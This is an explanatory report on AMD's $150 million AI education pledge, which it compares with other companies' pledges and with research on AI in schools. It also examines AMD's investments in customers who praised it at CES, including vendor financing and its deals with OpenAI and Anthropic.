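It is unclear what most of the money pays for. AMD has not said how many years the $150 million covers, how much of it is cash or who will receive it. The company runs competitions and free courses and donates hardware to universities, but some of this work began before the commitment. AMD does not appear to have said which of it counts toward the $150 million. The only payments Lisa Su announced on stage were three grants worth $60,000 in total.

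### The White House pledge

Su said the $150 million would go to "programs that bring AI into more classrooms and communities across the country". She announced the commitment near the end of the keynote, after she and Michael Kratsios had discussed the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. In its press release, AMD (2026) said it was making the commitment "in joining the pledge", a reference to the Pledge to America's Youth, a White House campaign for AI education.

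The campaign began in June 2025 with more than 60 organisations, two months after President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. Signatories promise to provide resources for young people and teachers over four years. According to the White House (2025), these can be grants, teaching materials, technology, teacher training, help with job skills, or expertise and mentoring. There is no minimum contribution, so a company can fulfil its pledge by offering a free online course.

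Kratsios said on stage that the White House had secured more than 200 pledges. The White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) had already listed AMD among the signatories on 8 September 2025, but the $150 million figure was new at CES.

The pledge is voluntary, and the White House announced no penalty for organisations that do nothing. American courts sometimes make a donor pay what it promised to a charity, especially if the charity has already acted on the promise. But AMD has not named a recipient for the $150 million, so it is hard to see who could sue, and the main pressure on AMD to pay is the embarrassment it would face if it didn't.

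If AMD spreads the money evenly over the pledge's four years, it will spend $37.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $35 billion. The whole $150 million comes to less than $3 for each American school pupil. The annual amount would still be about eight times what AMD donated in 2025 through its programme for matching employees' gifts and rewarding volunteers, which was $4.5 million according to the company's *Advancing Community Impact*.

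Kratsios also promoted the Presidential AI Challenge, a competition in which school students and teachers use AI to solve local problems. Education Week (2025) reported that national champions would receive $10,000, either for their school or for each team member. Kratsios said more than 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had signed up by January. By the awards in June, the challenge had drawn more than 20,000 participants, according to IANS's *Indian-American students among White House AI challenge winners*. One winning team built an app to prevent bullying. The White House (2026) also honoured a navigation aid for visually impaired people and a program that helps criminal investigators identify hotel rooms from pictures. Microsoft and Amazon each promised more than $1 million in prizes, but AMD's part in the challenge, if any, is unclear.

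### Courses and donated computers

After announcing the $150 million, Su said AMD was building research collaborations with more than 800 educational institutions around the world. It would also develop coursework for its open software and offer free online AI courses to more than 150,000 students in 2026. She didn't say whether the $150 million would pay for any of this.

AMD was already supporting universities before CES. In a letter published five months earlier with AMD's annual responsibility report, Su said the company had donated technology to more than 800 institutions in 2024 (AMD, 2025). The following year's figure was again more than 800, although it also included nonprofit organisations. AMD's *Advancing Innovation Worldwide* describes the support available to universities, including free software licences, donated hardware, teaching materials and access to a computing cluster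 for research. This support can be very useful to a university, but it does little to bring AI into schools.

The dollar value of donated GPUs and computing time depends on how AMD counts them. If AMD donates GPUs that would sell for $10 million and cost $5 million to make, the university receives $10 million of equipment, but AMD gives up $10 million only if it could have sold the chips to someone else. Computing time is even harder to value. Giving 150,000 students 50 hours each on a GPU would come to $15 million at $2 an hour, but if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, AMD's main extra cost would be electricity.

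An online course is cheaper still, because offering it to 150,000 students costs little more than offering it to 15,000. If AMD valued 150,000 places at $100 each, it could count another $15 million towards its total. It is unclear whether AMD counts its courses this way, or how many students had taken them by December.

### The robot barista

In 2025 AMD ran a national AI and robotics campaign with Hack Club, a nonprofit network for teenagers who write software and build hardware. Su called the campaign "a direct outcome of the AI education pledge". More than 15,000 high-school students signed up. They designed hardware projects, shared their progress online and could receive up to $400 to build an approved design, according to AMD (2025). Giving every student the full $400 would have cost about $6 million, or 4% of the commitment. The actual cost was probably much lower, because students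 had to complete a design and get it approved to receive the money.

AMD invited the top 20 teams to a hackathon, a weekend building contest, in Silicon Valley in December 2025. More than 15,000 people signed up for the campaign, but the press release for CES lists them all as hackathon participants. Hack Club promised each qualifier food, lodging and up to $400 towards a flight. The organisers supplied a small AMD computer, a robot arm and parts to customise it, and kept the tasks secret until the day.

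The winning team, Armtender, consisted of three teenagers from North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin who had never trained an AI model before. They built a robot that serves soft drinks. A motorised wheel brings the right can into position, and the robot's arm picks it up. They trained one model to do several tasks, using MI300X GPUs through AMD's cloud service. The finished model ran on a Ryzen AI laptop with three cameras.

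One of the students said the robot would try again after missing a can, although nobody had programmed it to. Students often train a robot arm like this by steering it through a task many times while a program records the camera images and the arm's movements. A model trained on these recordings predicts the arm's next movement from the camera images. After a miss, the cameras still show a can on the wheel and an empty gripper, much as they did before the first attempt, so the arm is likely to reach for the can again.

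The project shows that beginners with good equipment and expert help can build a working robot in a weekend. The hackathon was only for the most successful teams in a voluntary robotics contest, so it doesn't show what a typical pupil would gain.

Su surprised the three winners on stage with educational grants of $20,000 each. The grants total $60,000, which equals 0.04% of the $150 million.

### What AMD did next

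AMD's largest new programme for teenagers in 2026 was probably Stardance, a summer competition with Hack Club, NASA and GitHub Education. AMD (2026) said it was open to 13- to 18-year-olds from June to September, and that Hack Club hoped for 100,000 sign-ups in the United States and abroad. Participants earned "coins" for time spent on projects such as games, robots and AI assistants, and could exchange the coins for prizes including AMD GPUs. It is unclear how many joined. AMD did not mention the $150 million in its announcement.

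AMD also supported other education projects. In March its charitable foundation joined a group of donors to the Last Mile Education Fund, which gives quick awards, typically under $3,000, to students who are close to graduating. The awards cover problems, such as a car repair, that might otherwise force them to drop out. The foundation has paid for webinars in which NGCP, a network that encourages girls to study science and technology, shows educators how to teach about AI. In August more than 60 students built solar-powered cars with employees at AMD's Austin campus, though the event was already in its fourth year.

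AMD gave its main public update on the $150 million in a summary of its 2025–26 corporate responsibility report. It repeated that it had pledged the money "to expand AI education across the United States" and dated the pledge to 2025, but did not say how much it had spent.

By contrast, AMD (2026) announced in June that it would invest up to £2 billion in AI research and computing in the United Kingdom over five years. That amount is a maximum, but outsiders can check progress against the five-year timeline.

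### How the commitment compares

The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) collects promises from dozens of signatories, though it has no entry for AMD. Amazon and Intel (2025) also published details of their own. These are the main pledges by technology companies:

| Company | Amount | Period | What it will provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $150 million | Not stated | Programmes in classrooms and communities |
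| Google | $150 million, as part of a $1 billion commitment to education and job training | 3 years | Grants for AI education and digital wellbeing |
| Amazon | Up to $30 million, plus $1.5 million in prizes | By 2028 for the $30 million | Cloud computing credits; cash prizes |
| Nvidia | $25 million | 5 years | Possibly grants, donated infrastructure and training |
| Meta | More than $20 million | Not stated | AI resources for teachers and students |
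| xAI | $10 million | Not stated | AI education for underserved young people |
| Zoom | $5 million | 3 years | Grants |
| Anthropic | $1 million | 3 years | Support for school AI and cybersecurity programmes |
| Microsoft | No total; $1.25 million in prizes | One school year for free software | Copilot, its AI assistant, for every school pupil; prizes for teachers |
| Intel | No total | Not stated | Curriculum, training and technology for 250 schools |

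AMD's $150 million commitment is six times as large as Nvidia's $25 million, although Nvidia is a much bigger company. Nvidia's money is only for primary and secondary schools and is in addition to its existing training for universities. If AMD's total includes its donations to universities, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Google's grants are the closest match to AMD's commitment. They come to $50 million a year, compared with $37.5 million for AMD if it spends its $150 million over four years. Google also named two recipients, Code.org ($3 million) and the Flourish Fund ($2 million), so outsiders can at least ask them whether the money arrived.

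Microsoft's offer could be worth more than any sum in the table, or much less. The United States has about 54 million school pupils, so if a year of Copilot is worth $10 to each, the total is $540 million. If only one pupil in twenty uses it, the total falls to $27 million. Intel's promise to equip 250 schools has no dollar figure but is easier to check, because someone can count the schools.

### Who gains from the lessons?

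The government's argument for such pledges is mostly economic. When Kratsios announced the first signatories, he said that young people's expertise in AI was crucial to "maintaining American technological dominance". A simpler argument is that few schools can afford a data-centre GPU or have a teacher who can train a model on one, while chipmakers have plenty of GPUs and engineers. Without AMD's cloud service and the hackathon, the Armtender team might never have trained a robot.

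AMD gains too, because students who learn on its products may later choose them at work. This matters more to AMD than to most donors because Nvidia's great advantage in software is that so many developers already know CUDA, and AMD needs more people who know ROCm. Entrepreneur India's *AMD and DU Collaborate to Build Next-Gen AI Talent Pool* (2026) reported that AMD agreed in September 2026 to train up to 10,000 students at the University of Delhi over a year, with access to ROCm and free time on its GPUs. The head of AMD's Indian business said the opportunity was to give students "early access to the platforms and tools" behind real AI development. This programme can't help American classrooms, but it follows the same approach as AMD's online lessons, which include tutorials on Ryzen AI software and on running language models on AMD chips, alongside more general ones on writing prompts.

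How much this limits students depends on what they learn. Someone who trains a model in PyTorch on an AMD GPU can do almost the same thing on an Nvidia one. Skills with AMD's own tools for laptop chips transfer less easily. A school that builds its lessons around Copilot may be in a harder position still, because Microsoft promised free access for only one academic year.

The other objection is that donors often measure success by how many people they reach, and AMD's method can produce very large numbers. AMD's *Our Approach* says the company's giving benefited 104.8 million people between 2020 and 2025. This includes people who might gain useful knowledge from research done with donated AMD technology. For every $1 million of donations at market value, AMD assumes about 1.08 million such people in the first year, half as many in the second and a quarter as many in the third, for a total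 of 1.89 million. If the whole $150 million went to such donations, the formula would give 284 million beneficiaries, more than four-fifths of the population of the United States.

AMD has not applied the formula to the commitment, and it uses surveys instead to count people who use its donated technology directly. An outside firm checks the calculations but provides only limited assurance, and AMD does not independently verify the data that recipients send. A large number of beneficiaries is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything.

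### What AI does for school pupils

Doubts about technology in schools are also growing in the United States. *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) covers the June awards in that context. Randomised trials suggest that AI can help or hinder pupils' learning, depending on how they use it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when those pupils took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, probably because they had been copying answers. The version with hints raised practice scores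 by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam results.

AI has worked better with a teacher or tutor in charge. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided pupils as they used Copilot, mainly to practise English. Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the other pupils got no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of six more weeks of teaching.

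*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem, because every pupil in the trial had a human tutor. The AI suggested hints and questions to some tutors, and their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year, so 1% of AMD's commitment could pay for a year of something similar for 75,000 tutors.

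These trials are mostly about learning with AI. Lessons about AI, such as how a model learns or why it makes mistakes, are closer to what AMD offers, but good evidence on them is scarcer. Many studies of these lessons quiz pupils before and after a short course, with no comparison group. They can show that pupils remember some of the material, but not that they later use AI more wisely or find better jobs.

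AMD could help to fill this gap. If more schools apply for one of its programmes than it can take, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, test pupils at both the schools that got places and those that did not. Setting aside 1% of the $150 million would provide $1.5 million for the study.

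## Which partners has AMD invested in, and does it matter?

AMD has invested in five of the eight companies: Luma AI, World Labs, Liquid AI, Absci and Generative Bionics. It doesn't appear to own shares in AstraZeneca, Illumina or Blue Origin. The eight companies probably account for at most 1% of AMD's revenue, so these investments can't explain its rapid growth. They are a better reason to be cautious about the keynote, because AMD has invested in all three companies that praised its data-centre GPUs on stage.

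### What AMD has put into each company

Absci is the only one of the five for which the size of AMD's first investment is public. In January 2025, Absci (2025) announced that it had agreed to use AMD's chips and that AMD would buy $20 million of Absci shares in a private sale.

For the others, only the size of the whole funding round is public. Luma announced "significant participation" by AMD Ventures, AMD's investment arm, in its $900 million round but gave no amount. The round valued Luma at more than $4 billion, according to Martin. AMD led Liquid AI's $250 million round in December 2024 and joined a €70 million round for Generative Bionics a year later.

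AMD Ventures also backed World Labs in 2024, when the startup announced its first $230 million in funding, and AMD invested again in February 2026. In September, AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in AMD shares, making it AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*. EconoTimes reported that AMD completed the purchase on 16 November.

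| Company | Round AMD joined | AMD's own contribution | Known links to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absci | Private share sale, January 2025 | $20 million | None found |
| Liquid AI | $250 million, December 2024 | Not public | None found |
| Luma AI | $900 million, November 2025 | Not public | Nvidia is an investor |
| Generative Bionics | €70 million, late 2025 | Not public | None found |
| World Labs | $230 million, 2024; $1 billion, February 2026 | Not public; $8.2 billion in shares for the takeover | Nvidia invested; RTFM ran on its H100 |
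| AstraZeneca | None found | – | Ran drug-design models on Nvidia GPUs |
| Illumina | None found | – | Is adapting DRAGEN to Nvidia GPUs |
| Blue Origin | None found | – | None found |

AstraZeneca and Illumina are large publicly traded companies, so AMD could own a few of their shares without anyone noticing. A holding that small would hardly influence what their executives say.

### What the audience heard

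McClain told the audience about AMD's stake in Absci. "Lisa, you and Mark Papermaster invested in Absci roughly a year ago," he said. Papermaster is AMD's chief technology officer, and the money came from AMD, not from the two executives.

AMD has invested in Luma, Liquid AI and World Labs, but nobody mentioned this while their chief executives were on stage. Su told Luma's Amit Jain, "I know you have a lot of choices in compute," and asked why he had chosen AMD, which had helped to fund Luma less than seven weeks earlier.

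The companies had publicly announced these investments, but someone watching the keynote would have had to look them up. AMD had a second reason to show these startups at their best, because publicity that helps a startup raise money at a higher valuation makes AMD's shares in it more valuable.

### How vendor financing works

Vendor financing is a supplier's investment in, or loan to, a company that buys its products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $20 million of new shares in a startup, and the startup spends $15 million of that on the chipmaker's GPUs. If the GPUs cost $6.9 million to make, the chipmaker's gross margin on the sale is 54%, the same as AMD's gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

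| Step | Effect on cash | Effect on gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys the shares | −$20 million | None |
| Startup buys the GPUs | +$15 million | +$15 million |
| Chipmaker pays to make them | −$6.9 million | −$6.9 million |
| Total | −$11.9 million | +$8.1 million |

The chipmaker reports an extra $15 million in revenue and $8.1 million in gross profit, but no outside money has arrived and it has $11.9 million less cash than before. The gross profit and the change in cash differ by the $20 million it paid for the shares, which it records as an asset rather than a cost.

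If the startup fails, its shares become worthless and the chipmaker loses $11.9 million on a deal that at first looked profitable. If the startup finds its own customers and spends another $15 million of their money on GPUs each year, the chipmaker recovers its cash in about a year and a half and still owns the shares.

Both things have happened in earlier technology booms. In the late 1990s, the American company Lucent agreed to lend a young telephone company, Winstar, up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost both a customer and hundreds of millions of dollars in loans.

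### Is Luma a case of vendor financing?

AMD has invested in Luma, which uses AMD's GPUs, and holds a minority stake in HUMAIN's Saudi venture. Luma has agreed to buy the first 100 megawatts from that venture. These investments matter to some extent because AMD could profit from the chips it sells to the venture, its share of the venture's earnings and any rise in Luma's value. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD, describes the transaction as a "financing and strategic partnership".

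But Luma differs from the invented startup in two ways. First, it had been using AMD chips since early 2024, and its announcement listed AMD separately from its existing investors, so it probably decided to try AMD's chips well before AMD invested. Second, other investors put a lot of money into the round. If AMD contributed $100 million, for example, the others contributed $800 million, and Luma could have bought the same GPUs without AMD's money.

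The Saudi contract is also too big for AMD's investment to have paid for it. If AMD earns $10 billion per gigawatt of its systems, a cautious reading of what it told investors in 2025, then 100 megawatts would cost $1 billion, more than Luma raised from all its investors. Luma can afford that much capacity only by renting it over several years from someone who pays for the hardware up front.

HUMAIN is a clearer example of vendor financing than AMD is. It led Luma's funding round, and Martin reported a "key commitment" that much of Luma's data infrastructure would move to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN was in effect funding a future customer. AMD supplies HUMAIN, and the two had already announced a $10 billion collaboration in 2025.

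Absci looks even less like the example. Absci says it gets its AMD GPUs through Oracle's cloud, so its money goes to Oracle, and AMD benefits only if Oracle buys more chips as a result. Absci also has other sources of money. Its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) offers about 13.5 million new shares at $7.41 each, or $100 million in total, five times what AMD invested.

### Why pay your own customers?

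The best argument for these investments is that AMD has to make it worthwhile for customers to leave Nvidia. Suppose a startup would save $1 million a year by renting AMD GPUs but would first have to spend $3 million rewriting its software. It would take three years to break even, and few startups plan that far ahead. If AMD pays for part of the rewrite, the startup breaks even sooner and can switch now.

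AMD may get more in return than a single customer. If AMD fixed a fault in ROCm for Luma's engineers, later customers don't encounter it. Su told OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a lot of the MI455X and Helios reflected feedback from their engineering teams' work together. A startup that runs new kinds of models on AMD's chips can be a useful tester even if it buys few of them.

But AMD can get this feedback without buying shares. Its engineers moved AstraZeneca's models to the MI300X and tuned them, apparently without either company investing in the other. AstraZeneca can easily afford its own engineers, so this example doesn't show that a cash-strapped startup would have worked with AMD without an investment. Still, AMD could have offered Luma free engineering help or cheaper chips instead. Buying shares lets AMD gain if the startup does well, and it doesn't prompt other customers to ask for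 the same discount.

The main objection is that praise from a company AMD has invested in is weaker evidence that AMD's chips are good. As an invented example, suppose half of AMD's customers are satisfied, and all of those would praise it in public. Suppose also that 10% of dissatisfied independent companies would praise it out of politeness, but 50% of dissatisfied companies with AMD as a shareholder would. An independent company that praises AMD would then have a 91% chance of being satisfied, compared with 67% for a company AMD has funded.

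Praise from a funded customer is therefore still useful as evidence. It should carry more weight from Luma and World Labs than from Absci, because Nvidia had also invested in both, and a startup funded by two rivals has less reason to flatter either. World Labs lost that independence when it was taken over in November.

Of the eight companies, only Luma, World Labs and Absci vouched for Instinct GPUs by name or type, and AMD has invested in all three. The three companies with no known AMD investment spoke about other chips or named none. Independent evidence would be most useful for AI GPUs, because AMD has to win those customers from Nvidia, while it was already a strong supplier of CPUs and FPGAs.

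The other objection is that AMD could lose sales and investment value at the same time. If Luma ran out of money, AMD would lose some sales and the value of its Luma shares, whereas a supplier with no stake would lose only the sales. AMD can easily absorb those losses from one startup. It would be more serious if investors lost interest in AI altogether, because many customers would then cut their orders while AMD's stakes in them fell in value.

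### How much do the eight buy?

AMD's sales have grown so fast that small customers barely affect the total. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $10.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and quarterly revenue had reached $13.4 billion by the third. AMD expects about $17 billion in the fourth, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). That would bring the year's total to about $52 billion, up from $34.6 billion in 2025.

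None of the eight publishes what it spends on AMD products, but rough estimates are possible:

- If Luma was using 5,000 AMD GPUs at the time of CES, near the top of the range that its tenfold expansion implies, and they cost $25,000 each, someone paid AMD $125 million for them over about two years.
- All the EPYC processors and FPGA cards in Illumina's 890 NovaSeq X systems would come to $53 million at $10,000 apiece, spread over several years.
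- Absci's cash should last about two years, which suggests that it spends some $90 million a year. If a tenth of that goes on computing, Oracle gets $9 million, and AMD gets less.

The other partners probably add little. AstraZeneca's published project was small, and Generative Bionics and Blue Origin have so far needed chips only for prototypes and tests. Liquid AI helps AMD mainly by giving people a reason to buy laptops with AMD chips. World Labs may have rented a lot of GPUs in 2026, but AMD completed its takeover of the company in mid-November, so anything World Labs now buys directly from AMD is an internal transfer and adds nothing to AMD's reported revenue.

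Even if the eight spent $500 million on AMD products in 2026, probably a generous estimate, that would be just under 1% of AMD's revenue. Delivering Luma's full 100 megawatts could add $1 billion, but AMD's latest plan for the Saudi venture puts its next phase in 2027.

The smaller customers matter slightly more to AMD's embedded business, which sells chips for machines such as sequencers and robots. That business brought in $1.1 billion in the third quarter, up 29% from a year earlier. But AMD's growth comes mostly from data centres, which brought in $8.5 billion, nearly twice as much as a year before.

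### The much larger deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to ITVARnews' *AMD + OpenAI announce strategic partnership to deploy 6-Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2025). In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, or roughly 10% of the company, at one cent each.

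OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as it installs more GPUs and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $60 billion OpenAI would pay for 6 gigawatts of GPUs at $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, but their shares would be worth more than three times their price the day before the deal.

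OpenAI's warrants gain value when AMD's share price rises, so Brockman, who spoke just before Jain at CES, had a stronger financial reason to praise AMD than any of the eight.

The Anthropic agreement works the other way round, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* points out. AMD (2026) announced on 22 July that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of its GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. This is vendor financing, much like the invented example, but AMD's money would cover a smaller part of the purchase. At $10 billion a gigawatt, Anthropic would spend $20 billion on the full 2 gigawatts, four times AMD's maximum investment.

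Anthropic was also an AMD customer before the deal. *AMD Lands Anthropic In 2GW Instinct MI450 Deal* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Anthropic already used the MI355X and that its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company runs its work on a range of hardware.

The $5 billion is 250 times AMD's original investment in Absci. It is also about twice the roughly $2.5 billion that all investors together put into the five startups in the rounds listed above. If circular financing is a danger to AMD, the danger comes from deals of this size.

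Warrants protect AMD better than a cash investment if the AI boom ends. If OpenAI stops buying, it earns no more warrants, and AMD keeps the remaining shares. Any cash AMD has already paid to Anthropic would be at risk. But warrants make AMD's profits harder to interpret. Blackwood reports that the fair value of AMD's liabilities for customer warrants changed by $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of its operating income.

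The Bank of England warned about circular AI financing in November 2026. AMD's deals fit that description fairly well, because OpenAI can earn a stake in AMD while AMD owns stakes in other customers. AMD hasn't published what it paid for most of its stakes in the five startups, so outsiders can't tell how much of that investment comes back as sales.

Not all of AMD's large customers need a supplier's cash. Meta, which has agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, makes large profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on investors. On AMD's results call in November, an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. Su replied that AMD could see where the GPUs would go and had "good visibility" into land and power, Kovar reported. In the remarks Kovar quotes, Su doesn't say where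 the customers will get the money.
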